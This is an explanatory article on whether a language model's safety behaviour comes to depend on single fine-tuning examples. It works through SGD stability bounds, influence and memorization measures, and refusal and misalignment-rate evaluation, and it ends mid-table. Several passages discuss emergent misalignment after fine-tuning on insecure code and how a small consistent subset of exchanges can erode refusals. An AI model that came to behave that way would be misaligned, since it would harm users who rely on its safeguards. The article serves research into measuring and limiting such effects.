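# Does longer fine-tuning make a model's values depend on individual training examples?

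## What would it mean for a model's values to depend on one training example?

Developers first pre-train a language model on a very large body of text, after which it can continue almost any passage. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Much of a model's safety behaviour comes from fine-tuning, including which requests it refuses and what advice it gives on risky questions. A fine-tuning dataset may contain only a few thousand examples, and developers often train the model on it more than once. A few of those examples, or even a single one, might therefore shape how the finished model behaves, and longer training might increase their influence.

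### How fine-tuning works

Suppose a developer has written 1,000 exchanges, each pairing a user's request with the answer the model should give. In 200 of them, the request is harmful and the answer is a polite refusal. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on an example. For text, the loss is low when the model gives the desired answer a high probability.

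Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this using one example or a small batch at a time. It computes the direction in which the parameters would have to move to reduce the loss on that example or batch, and moves them a little that way. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2016), in *Train faster, generalize better*, write the update as

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t \nabla f(w_t; z_{i_t})$$

where $w_t$ stands for the parameters at step $t$, $z_{i_t}$ for the example whose turn it is, $f$ for the loss and $\nabla f$ for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate $\alpha_t$ sets how far the parameters move. One such update is a step, and one full pass over the training data is an epoch. With batches of ten, the 1,000 exchanges make an epoch of 100 steps. After three epochs the model has taken 300 steps and met every exchange three times.

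Two runs on the same data can produce different models because training involves random choices. SGD may draw examples at random at every step, or shuffle the dataset and cycle through it. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as data order. Many developers use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With LoRA, the seed usually also fixes the random starting values of those matrices.

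### Values as measured behaviour

No parameter carries a label such as "honesty". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, define a model's values as a latent, stable structure of preferences, and note that researchers usually infer it from what the model does. Simply asking the model works poorly. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard psychological questionnaire on values, then had them choose between courses of action in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The values the models endorsed on the questionnaire correlated at only 0.32 with the values their choices expressed. (Human participants managed 0.41.)

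Safety behaviour, meaning measured conduct, is therefore the better thing to track, though it is more modest. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that behavioural evidence supports only the claim that a behaviour occurs at a certain rate in a stated setting, under a stated evaluator. Such a rate does not reveal an inner goal.

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) counts a high rate as good on harmful prompts and a low rate as good on harmless ones. Across 21 open-weight models, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts on one benchmark and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of the harmful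 ones. A fine-tuning experiment that reports refusals on only one kind of prompt can therefore miss changes in how the model responds to the other.

Researchers also need a way to decide what counts as a refusal. They used to search responses for keywords, but now they mostly use another language model as a judge. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), the judge written for harmful prompts classified 98% of 120 test responses correctly. On harmless prompts, its agreement with human raters was only 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A judge with stricter criteria reached 0.81.

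The misalignment rate is used mainly in research on emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful conduct that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data such as insecure code. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a typical procedure. The model answers 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 on alignment and, separately, on coherence. Refusals, stray code and answers that score below 50 on coherence are excluded. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers that score below 30 on alignment. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses the same cut-offs and explains that the coherence test is meant to keep gibberish from counting as harm.

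Training for too long or at too high a learning rate garbles some answers. Those answers are excluded from the misalignment rate, so the rate can shift even if the other answers stay the same. In the trait-space study, fine-tuning on insecure code at the default learning rate damaged two models' output so much that the researchers halved the learning rate. Scoring also affects the result. When Gupta and colleagues re-scored identical responses with different judges and threshold rules, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A comparison between two fine-tuned models therefore needs the same prompts, judge and thresholds for both. It also needs repeated sampling, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. On an emoji-prediction task, Zhang and colleagues got inconsistent answers to over half of the queries in five tries, even at a setting meant to keep randomness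 low.

### Dependence as a counterfactual

A behaviour depends on a training example if the behaviour would have been different without it. We can't tell this from reading the example, because a shocking answer may have no effect if fifty others encourage the same behaviour, and a dull one may be enough to change what the model does. The direct test is to train the same starting model twice with the same seed, on neighbouring datasets (two training sets that are identical except for one example), and compare the two resulting models on the same prompts.

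Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran this test for pre-training. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. The versions differed only in one of the 256 rows of text in the batch at step 200 of 9,536. They checked that paired runs had identical weights up to that step, so any later difference had to come from the row. For comparison, they measured how far apart two runs end up when only the seed differs.

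Theorists have defined dependence precisely in several ways. Below, $A$ is the training procedure, $S$ is the dataset and $A(S)$ is the resulting model.

**Uniform stability.** The notion goes back to Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff. In the version of Hardt and colleagues, a procedure is $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if, for all neighbouring datasets $S$ and $S'$ and every example $z$,

$$\mathbb{E}_A\,f(A(S); z) \;\le\; \epsilon + \mathbb{E}_A\,f(A(S'); z)$$

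In other words, swapping one training example changes the loss, averaged over seeds, by at most $\epsilon$, even for the most fragile dataset, the most consequential swap and the prompt most affected. Hardt and colleagues bound $\epsilon$ for SGD in terms of the number of steps and the learning rate. The guarantee is strong because it covers every case, but that can also make it far too pessimistic about a developer's actual data. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, note that on a toy classification problem the worst test point usually lies far from any real data. They also define a version that fixes the dataset and varies only the replacement and the test point, which is closer to what a developer wants to know.

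**On-average stability.** Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018), in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replace most of the worst cases with averages:

$$\sup_i \mathbb{E}_A\,\mathbb{E}_{S,z}\left[f(A(S); z) - f(A(S^{(i)}); z)\right] \le \epsilon(\theta)$$

Here $S^{(i)}$ is the dataset $S$ with example $i$ replaced by $z$, a fresh draw from the same source. Only the model $A(S^{(i)})$ has trained on $z$, so comparing it with $A(S)$ measures how much higher the loss on a typical example is when the model has not trained on it. The symbol $\theta$ covers the source of the data and the starting point of training, which in fine-tuning is an already capable model.

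**Memorization score.** For a model that assigns a label $y_i$ to an input $x_i$, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, use

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. In words, the score is how much more often the model gets an example right when that example was in its training data. If 90% of runs with the example get it right and 30% of runs without it do, the score is 0.6.

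**Influence.** Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, give the general form for a training example $z_k$:

$$\mathrm{Inf}(z_k) = m(A(S)) - m(A(S^{\setminus k}))$$

The measurement $m$ can be anything one can compute from a trained model. An example's influence is the change its presence makes in a chosen behaviour. If the model refuses 60% of harmful prompts after training on all 1,000 exchanges, and 64% after training without exchange 412, that exchange's influence on refusal is −4 points. Researchers also study partial removal, in which the example stays in the training set but counts for less. They usually estimate influence because retraining the model for every example takes too much computation.

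Feldman and Zhang point out that memorization is an example's influence on itself. This limits what it can show about values, because a model can memorize one exchange and still treat every other request as before. The stability measures are also limited, because they track loss. A small change in loss can change whether a model refuses if it was about equally likely to refuse or comply, while a large change can leave every refusal in place. Only influence, with a safety measure as $m$, directly measures whether behaviour depends on an example.

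### Replacing an example or removing it

Both stability definitions replace an example, while the memorization score and influence remove one. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) finds that this difference considerably changes what one can prove. Lei (2025) shows in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* that the effect of a replacement is at most twice the corresponding bound for removal, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition. However, a small effect from replacement does not guarantee a small effect from removal. Lei's counterexample is a procedure that reports the average of the data, but adds 1 whenever the number of data points is odd. Replacing a point barely changes the result, whereas removing one shifts it by about 1.

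Nobody fine-tunes a model that way, but removing an example does cause a practical problem. Every later example moves up one place in the list, so the batches change along with the data. The experiments in *LoRIF* (2026) avoid this by deleting the example from its own batch, which shrinks from eight examples to seven, and leaving all other batches unchanged.

### Movement, dependence and randomness

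A change in a model's safety behaviour after fine-tuning does not show that the change depends on particular training examples. In a made-up case, a model refuses 90.0% of 1,000 harmful test prompts before fine-tuning. The developer fine-tunes it on the 1,000 exchanges with three seeds, then repeats the runs twice, once without exchange 17 and once without exchange 412.

| Refusal rate after fine-tuning | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
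|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 exchanges | 60.1% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| Without exchange 17 | 60.0% | 59.9% | 60.2% |
| Without exchange 412 | 60.1% | 59.8% | 60.1% |

Suppose refusal falls by about 30 points in every run, whichever exchange the developer leaves out. Dependence on any single exchange, read down a column, is at most 0.1 point, or one test prompt in a thousand. Variation between seeds, read along a row, is a few tenths of a point. The fine-tuning has seriously damaged the model's safety behaviour, but no single exchange is responsible.

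If the first row instead read 52%, 60% and 68%, and the rows below it matched to within 0.1 point, movement would still average 30 points and dependence would still be nearly zero, but the seed would have a large effect. A researcher who trained once on the full data with seed 1, and once without exchange 17 with seed 3, would find a gap of 16 points and might wrongly attribute it to the exchange. *f-INE* (2025) reports that losses on individual test points vary significantly between training runs, and that common influence scores pick out different examples from one seed to the next. Pairing runs by seed removes much of the problem but requires many training runs. *LoRIF* used 2,550 to measure 50 removals over 50 paired seeds.

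Removing an example can also change how much the results vary between training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. In a small regression problem, they found an example whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. In a safety setting, if removing an exchange left the average refusal rate at 60% but let individual runs range from 40% to 80%, comparing averages would miss the effect.

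### From one example to a subset

A group of exchanges can have a large effect on a model's values even when the values barely depend on any single exchange. Suppose that 300 of the 1,000 exchanges show the model going along with doubtful requests, and that together these cause the whole fall in refusal. If all 300 are removed, refusal stays at 90%. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' formula extends directly to such a group, whose influence here is −30 points. If the developer removes the 300 exchanges one after another, the changes must add up to 30 points, an average of only 0.1 point each. But the first 290 removals may change almost nothing, because the remaining exchanges are enough to keep refusal low, and the last ten may then account for nearly all 30 points. The influences of single exchanges, measured on the full dataset, can therefore badly understate the influence of a group.

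Under uniform stability, replacing $k$ training examples can change the expected loss on any example by at most $k\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ covers every pair of neighbouring datasets. A figure measured for one particular dataset gives no such bound, since the dataset is different after the first replacement. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker deal with this by computing a region of parameter space that contains every model reachable with up to $k$ replacements. This region becomes a looser bound as training gets longer or the network gets deeper.

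The answer also depends on how one picks the $k$ examples. Removing a random ten out of 1,000 will usually have little effect, but removing the most influential ten may have a noticeable one. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten, so nobody can try them all, and a search that finds no influential subset does not prove that none exists. Removing a large subset also shortens training. Without 300 of the exchanges, an epoch at ten per batch takes 70 steps instead of 100. To isolate the effect of the examples, an experimenter has to keep the number of steps the same or replace the removed exchanges with neutral ones.

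## How fast can one example's effect grow during training?

Hardt and colleagues bound the effect of one example by following two training runs side by side. One run trains on a dataset $S$ of $n$ examples and the other on a neighbouring dataset $S'$. Both start from the same parameters and share a seed, so at every step they draw the example at the same position in their datasets. The proof tracks the distance between the two sets of parameters:

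$$\delta_t = \|w_t - w'_t\|$$

This distance is zero at the start, and it stays zero until the runs first draw the swapped example.

Pairing the runs by seed is only a proof technique, because uniform stability compares averages over seeds, and those averages are the same however the runs are paired.

### What one step does to the distance

To get from parameters to loss, the proof assumes that the loss is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds $L$:

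$$|f(u;z) - f(v;z)| \le L\,\|u-v\|$$

After $T$ steps, the two models' losses on any example therefore differ by at most $L\,\delta_T$. The same assumption means that no gradient is longer than $L$.

If a step draws the swapped example, the two runs compute gradients on different examples. In the worst case, the gradients point in opposite directions. Each run moves at most $\alpha_t L$, so the distance between them grows by at most $2\alpha_t L$.

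On every other step the runs train on the same example. The distance can still change, because the runs stand at different points and so compute different gradients. To limit this, the proof assumes that the loss is $\beta$-smooth, which means that the gradient cannot change abruptly:

$$\|\nabla f(u) - \nabla f(v)\| \le \beta\,\|u-v\|$$

Suppose a model has one parameter, $w$, and its loss on the shared example is $\frac{h}{2}(w-a)^2$, where $h$ is the curvature. One step moves $w$ to $w - \alpha h(w-a)$, which multiplies the distance between the runs by $|1-\alpha h|$. Smoothness allows any $h$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If $h$ is positive, the runs move closer together unless the learning rate is so high that they overshoot $a$ and end up at least as far apart as before. If $h$ is zero, the distance stays the same, and if $h$ is negative, the runs move apart. With any number of parameters,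 a shared step can multiply the distance by at most $1+\alpha\beta$.

A convex loss has no hilltops: a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Convex and smooth losses obey a standard inequality,

$$\langle u-v,\ \nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\rangle \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|^2$$

which says that the difference between the gradients always pulls the two runs together to some extent. If $u'$ and $v'$ are the positions after a shared step, expanding the square gives

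$$\|u'-v'\|^2 \le \|u-v\|^2 - \alpha\left(\tfrac{2}{\beta}-\alpha\right)\|\nabla f(u)-\nabla f(v)\|^2$$

As long as the learning rate is at most $2/\beta$, the last term cannot increase the distance between the runs, so the distance can grow only at steps that use the swapped example.

### The bound for convex losses

If SGD draws examples at random, it picks the swapped one with probability $1/n$ at each step. On average, therefore,

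$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le \left(1-\tfrac1n\right)\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \tfrac1n\left(\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + 2\alpha_t L\right) = \mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2\alpha_t L}{n}$$

Adding this up from $\delta_0 = 0$ gives an expected distance of at most $\frac{2L}{n}\sum_t \alpha_t$. Multiplying by $L$ turns the distance into a difference in loss:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

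The theorem also covers SGD that shuffles the data and cycles through it, where the swapped example comes up exactly once per epoch. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that stopping early limits the cumulative influence of individual examples.

With a constant learning rate $\alpha$ and $E$ epochs, SGD takes $T = En$ steps, and the bound becomes

$$\epsilon \le 2L^2\alpha E$$

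For a given number of epochs, the bound does not depend on the size of the dataset, because each draw from a larger dataset is less likely to hit the swapped example but an epoch contains proportionally more draws. With $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound is 0.02 after one epoch and 0.2 after ten, whether the developer has a thousand examples or a million. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of epochs leaves the bound unchanged. More data lowers the bound only if the number of steps does not rise in proportion. At the same learning rate, the bound after 10,000 steps is 0.2 with 1,000 examples and 0.002 with 100,000.

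For a language model, the loss on an answer is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it. A loss difference of 0.2 multiplies or divides that probability by about 1.22, so a 50% chance of refusing could become 61% or 41%. A difference of 0.02 would move it by about one percentage point. The bound is proportional to $L^2$, so with $L=10$ it would be 20 after ten epochs, which would allow almost any change in the probability.

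Developers often lower the learning rate during a run. The bound depends on the sum of the learning rates, so lowering the rate linearly to zero roughly halves the bound.

Training in batches also lowers the bound. In a batch of $B$ examples, the swapped one supplies only $1/B$ of the averaged gradient, so each encounter adds at most $2\alpha L/B$ to the distance. The model still encounters the example once per epoch, so the bound falls to $2L^2\alpha E/B$. With batches of ten and a learning rate of 0.01, the bound after ten epochs is 0.02, compared with 0.2 without batching. If the developer raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, the two changes cancel.

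### Strongly convex losses forget

A loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex if it curves upward in every direction at least as much as a quadratic with curvature $\gamma$. In the one-parameter example, $h$ is then at least $\gamma$. With a constant learning rate of at most $1/\beta$, every shared step shrinks the distance by a factor of at most $1-\alpha\gamma$, and the recursion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_{t+1}] \le (1-\alpha\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t] + \frac{2\alpha L}{n}$$

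The swapped example keeps pushing the runs apart, while the shared examples keep pulling them together. The pull grows with the distance and the push does not, so they balance at a distance of $2L/(\gamma n)$. The loss can therefore differ by at most

$$\epsilon \le \frac{2L^2}{\gamma n}$$

This bound doesn't depend on the number of steps or the learning rate. With $L=1$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $n=1{,}000$, it is 0.02 after one epoch or a thousand. At a learning rate of 0.01, each shared step removes a thousandth of the gap, so an epoch of 1,000 steps removes about 63% of the gap left by an earlier encounter with the example. Ten times as many examples would lower the bound to 0.002, even with the same number of epochs.

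The result requires the parameters to stay in a bounded region, because a strongly convex loss gets steeper without limit far from its minimum and no single $L$ can bound its slope everywhere. Hardt and colleagues move the parameters back to the region's edge whenever a step would take them outside it. This correction never increases the distance between the runs.

### Losses that reach the bounds

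An upper bound can lie far above anything that actually happens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, show that better analysis cannot do much to lower these ones without further assumptions. They construct a convex, smooth and Lipschitz loss and a pair of neighbouring datasets for which

$$\epsilon \ge \frac{L}{2n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t$$

With $L=1$ this is a quarter of the upper bound, and it grows with steps and learning rate in the same way.

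In the construction, the swapped example pushes the parameters along a direction $v$ in one dataset and along $-v$ in the other. The loss is otherwise flat along $v$, so no other example reduces the gap between the two sets of parameters. The gap widens by $\alpha_t$ each time training uses the swapped example. The closest equivalent in fine-tuning would be a single exchange on a subject that no other exchange covers.

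For strongly convex losses, Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound of $1/(16\gamma n)$. Like the upper bound, it does not depend on $T$ and shrinks as $1/n$, so the upper bound's $1/n$ rate cannot be improved. They also remark that the steady growth in the convex case is uncommon in practice, where more steps often do not worsen performance on new data. Both the upper and lower bounds describe the worst case, and a typical example may have far less effect.

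### Neural networks and exponential growth

The loss of a neural network is not convex, so shared steps can widen the gap. With a constant learning rate of 0.01 and $\beta=1$, each shared step can multiply the distance by up to 1.01. Over 1,000 steps, the distance can grow by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. A gap of one millionth could therefore grow to 0.02, even if the runs never drew the swapped example again. The maximum factor is about 20 over 300 steps and about nine trillion over 3,000.

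The table compares the upper bounds for $n=1{,}000$, $L=1$, $\beta=1$, a constant learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 1. The strongly convex row uses $\gamma=0.1$. The last row comes from running the same recursion with a growth factor of 1.01.

| Loss | Largest factor per shared step | Bound after 1 epoch | Bound after 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
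| Convex | 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Non-convex | 1.01 | about 42 | about $3\times10^{40}$ |

The non-convex figures are useless as guarantees. *Stability and Generalization of Push-Sum Based Decentralized Optimization over Directed Graphs* (2026), which analyzes training spread over many machines, obtains the same exponential form for a constant learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues show that this problem does not come from a careless proof. They place the swapped example on a hilltop: the loss curves downward along the direction in which it pushes, so the two runs roll down opposite sides. At a constant learning rate, the resulting difference in loss is at least

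$$\epsilon \ge \frac{e^{aT/2}}{n^2}$$

where $a$ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the curvature. If $a=0.02$ and $n=1{,}000$, this is 0.02 after 1,000 steps and 485 after 2,000. The construction needs a slope that continues indefinitely. In a network whose loss cannot fall below zero, the runs would eventually reach flatter ground or a valley, and the growth would slow. But smoothness alone does not guarantee that this happens before the gap becomes large.

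### The late first encounter

Hardt and colleagues prove a useful bound for non-convex losses, but only for a learning rate that falls quickly. The rate must never rise and must be at most $c/t$ at step $t$, for some constant $c$. A step on an example both runs share then multiplies the distance between them by at most $1+\beta c/t$. Because these factors shrink towards 1, their product from step $t_0$ to step $T$ is at most about $(T/t_0)^{\beta c}$. The bound therefore grows as a power of the number of steps rather than exponentially.

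Under such a schedule, a gap can grow much more if it opens early. With $\beta c = 1$, a gap that opens at step 10 can grow a hundredfold by step 1,000, while one that opens at step 500 can only double. An example seen early also produces a larger update, because the learning rate is still high.

Early encounters are unlikely, however. The chance that SGD draws the swapped example within the first $t_0$ steps is at most $t_0/n$. The proof picks a cut-off $t_0$ and treats any encounter before it as a total loss: the two models may differ by 1, which is the maximum because the theorem assumes losses between 0 and 1. In the remaining cases the two runs are still identical at step $t_0$. Together, with $q$ short for $\beta c$, these give

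$$\epsilon \;\le\; \frac{t_0}{n} + (T/t_0)^{q}\cdot\frac{2L^2}{\beta\,(n-1)}$$

A later cut-off raises the first term and lowers the second. The best compromise yields the theorem:

$$\epsilon \;\le\; \left(1+\tfrac1q\right)\frac{\left(2cL^2\,T^{q}\right)^{1/(q+1)}}{n-1}$$

With $L=\beta=c=1$ and $n=1{,}000$, the bound for 1,000 steps is 0.09, and the best cut-off is around step 45. For 10,000 steps the bound is 0.28, so training ten times as long roughly triples it. For a convex loss on the same schedule, the bounds are only 0.015 and 0.020.

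This protection mostly applies during the first epoch. If SGD shuffles the data, it has used every example by the end of that epoch, and only the lower learning rate helps in later ones. With large batches, the swapped example also tends to appear sooner. When every step uses the full dataset, the swapped example is included from the first step, and Hardt and colleagues could not prove any reasonable stability for non-convex losses in that case.

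For learning rates of $a/(\beta t)$, Zhang and colleagues argue for a better rate, $T^a/n^{1+a}$. With $T=En$ this equals $E^a/n$, which barely rises with training length when $a$ is small. At $a=0.05$, going from one epoch to ten would add 12%. They give a lower bound of $T^a/(6n^{1+a})$ for small $a$. Their upper bound is $2L^2T^a/n^{1+a}$ for shuffled data, with an extra factor of order $\log n$ for random draws.

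The upper bound deserves caution because its proof estimates the gap after a first encounter at step $t$ with a formula that gives the swapped example only a $1/n$ chance of being drawn at each later step. Given that the encounter happens, the first update on that example adds $n$ times as much to the gap as the formula allows. This error matters most for examples drawn early, while the learning rate is high. The lower bound does not depend on this part of the proof, but the claimed improvement over the earlier theorem is less certain.

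Learning rates in fine-tuning seldom fall as fast as $c/t$, so a developer usually cannot rely on either non-convex bound. In practice, though, one example's effect grows much more slowly than the exponential worst case. Hardt and colleagues trained image classifiers and a small language model on pairs of datasets that differed in one example, and the distance between the resulting parameters grew more slowly than linearly with the number of steps. It grew faster when they placed the substituted image at the start of each epoch instead of the end, as the argument about late encounters suggests. Halving the learning rate typically about halved the gap between training and test error. The worst-case bounds are too pessimistic partly because they don't account for the data or the starting point, and an already capable model may start where the loss surface is much flatter.

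### Kinks, rounding and momentum

Even for convex losses, a step on the same example is guaranteed not to increase the distance between two runs only if the loss is smooth. The hinge loss, which many classifiers use, has a kink where its slope jumps. Two runs on either side of the kink compute quite different gradients from the same example, however close together they are. Convexity still prevents these gradients from pushing the runs directly apart, but a sideways push can increase the squared distance by as much as $4\alpha^2L^2$ at each step. Over $T$ steps, the gap can grow to about $2\alpha L\sqrt{T}$.

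Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, work this out for parameters confined to a ball of radius 1 and for $L=1$. The expected distance between the runs is at most

$$\min\left\{1,\tfrac{T}{n}\right\}4\alpha\sqrt{T} + \frac{4\alpha T}{n}$$

They prove a lower bound of the same order when the model has enough parameters. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $n=1{,}000$, the upper bound is about 1.3 after one epoch, compared with 0.02 for a smooth convex loss. After ten epochs, the upper bound exceeds 2, the width of the ball, so it no longer rules out any outcome.

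In this setting, a second epoch can make the loss on new data much worse. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) constructs problems where this happens with a learning rate of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, the best choice for a single pass. After one pass, the expected loss on new data is within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the best possible. After a second pass, it is a constant amount above the best possible, no matter how large the dataset is. Every example is new to SGD during the first pass, but afterwards the parameters can already encode the whole training set, and further steps can move them towards a solution that fits only those examples. These constructions concern the fit to the dataset as a whole, so they do not show that any one example becomes more influential.

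Rounding can also separate the runs. Shin and Park (2026), in *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters*, study SGD that rounds every update to a fixed grid. Two nearly equal updates may round to different grid points, so the runs can move apart even on a step where both use the same example. For smooth convex losses and at least two parameters, the worst-case gap then grows as $T^2/n$ instead of $T/n$, so doubling the number of steps quadruples it. Their grid is evenly spaced, unlike the floating-point numbers normally used for language models, so the result is more useful as a warning about low precision than as an estimate for actual fine-tuning.

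Hardt and colleagues left open whether momentum makes training less stable. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous update to each new one, so an example keeps pushing the parameters for many steps after it is used. If the fraction is 0.9, these pushes add up to ten times the first. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) prove in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* that training remains stable for smooth convex losses, using an average measure of how far apart the parameters end up. A momentum fraction $m$ worsens their bound by a factor of order $1/(1-m)^{3/2}$, or about 32 at 0.9, and this factor does not grow with the number of steps.

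Most developers fine-tune language models with Adam or one of its variants. These methods divide each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. A small gradient can therefore produce a large step, so the limit of $\alpha L$ on step length no longer holds. The coupling idea still applies, but the numerical bounds for SGD do not carry over.

### Weight decay, clipping and averaging

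Weight decay shrinks all parameters slightly at every step, which also shrinks the distance between the two runs. With decay rate $\mu$, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha\mu)\,w_t - \alpha\nabla f(w_t; z_{i_t})$$

and the largest growth factor on a shared step falls from $1+\alpha\beta$ to $1+\alpha(\beta-\mu)$. In the example with a factor of 1.01, a decay rate of 0.5 reduces it to 1.005, and the growth over 1,000 steps drops from about 21,000 to about 147. Once $\mu$ reaches $\beta$, shared steps cannot widen the gap at all. But a common setting such as $\mu=0.01$ still leaves growth of about 19,000.

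In the convex case, even mild weight decay eventually helps, because it makes the loss strongly convex with $\gamma=\mu$. For $\mu=0.01$, $n=1{,}000$ and $L=1$, the bound never exceeds 0.2. Without decay, the convex bound at a learning rate of 0.01 reaches 0.2 after ten epochs, so this cap matters for a fifty-epoch run but not for a three-epoch one. Zhang and colleagues point out that strong decay keeps the model from fitting its training data well. In fine-tuning that updates all the weights, it would also pull the pre-trained weights towards zero.

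Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit $C$, so the push from the swapped example is at most $2\alpha C$, however unusual that example is. Hardt and colleagues treat clipping as a way to control $L$, but it changes only the updates, not the steepness of the loss. Only one of the two factors of $L$ in the convex bound therefore becomes $C$. If $L=10$ and $C=1$, the bound after ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 falls from 20 to 2, provided that shared steps remain harmless after clipping. Clipping a whole batch's gradient gives weaker protection than clipping each example's, because one extreme example can still determine the direction of the batch's gradient.

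Averaging the parameters over all steps, instead of keeping only the last ones, halves the convex bound:

$$\epsilon \le \frac{\alpha T L^2}{n}$$

Averaging the parameters over all training steps halves the bound on one example's effect, because an encounter with the example at step $t$ changes only the parameter values that come after it. An early encounter changes nearly all the values in the average, a late one changes few, and the typical encounter changes half. For ten epochs at $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound falls from 0.2 to 0.1, but it still grows in proportion to training length. The theorem does not extend to neural networks, and for losses with kinks the lower bounds of Bassily and colleagues still hold under averaging.

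### When several examples change

Swapping $k$ examples one at a time changes the expected loss by at most $k\epsilon$ in total. For convex losses, the coupling argument gives the same bound directly, because each step draws a swapped example with probability $k/n$ instead of $1/n$. At $L=1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, the bound for ten swapped examples is 0.2 after one epoch and 2 after ten epochs.

The total can be much smaller than $k\epsilon$ if the swapped examples pull in different directions, but it can come close to $k\epsilon$ if they all pull the same way. In the convex construction of Zhang and colleagues, suppose $k$ examples all push along $v$ in one dataset and along $-v$ in the other. Each time training uses one of these examples, the gap widens by the same amount, so it grows $k$ times as fast as with one. The worst case for a subset, as for a single example, is therefore consistent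 examples of a behaviour that the rest of the data never addresses.

The curvature of the loss determines whether the effect depends on the number of such examples or on their share of the dataset. For a convex loss and a fixed number of epochs, the bound is $2L^2\alpha E k$, which doesn't depend on the dataset size $n$. Ten consistent examples can have the same effect among a thousand as among a million. For a strongly convex loss, the bound is $2L^2k/(\gamma n)$, which depends on the share $k/n$, because training on the other examples keeps shrinking the effect.

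## When does longer training stop adding to the dependence?

The worst-case bounds assume that each time training reaches the swapped example, the two runs can move apart by the maximum amount, $2\alpha L$, in the tenth epoch as much as in the first. In practice, the added separation usually shrinks as training continues. If a model already gives the desired answer a probability of 99%, the loss on that example is low and its gradient is small.

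For a loss that is $\beta$-smooth and never negative, this follows from a short argument. A step of size $1/\beta$ down the gradient lowers the loss by at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/(2\beta)$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so it must have been at least that large to begin with. Therefore

$$\|\nabla f(w;z)\| \le \sqrt{2\beta f(w;z)}$$

and the push from an example fades as the model fits it.

### Counting the losses met along the run

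Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, put this inequality in place of the fixed constant $L$. They measure on-average model stability, which is the distance between the parameters of two runs on neighbouring datasets, averaged over seeds, over datasets and over which example changes. For convex, smooth losses and learning rates of at most $2/\beta$, they prove

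$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|w_{T+1}-w^{(i)}_{T+1}\|\right] \le \frac{2\sqrt{2\beta}}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\,\mathbb{E}\sqrt{F_S(w_t)}$$

where $w^{(i)}$ comes from the run with example $i$ replaced, and $F_S$ is the average loss on the training data. The proof follows the same two coupled runs as before. Only the size of the push differs: it now depends on how badly the model is doing when it meets the example.

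Suppose $\beta=1$, the learning rate is 0.01, the batch size is 1 and the average training loss starts at 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the desired answer. Then $\sqrt{2\beta F_S}=1$, and the first epoch adds 0.02 to the bound, the same as in the worst-case bound with $L=1$. The table shows the accumulated bound for four ways the loss might change, assuming the loss is constant within each epoch.

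| Average training loss | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 10 epochs | 100 epochs |
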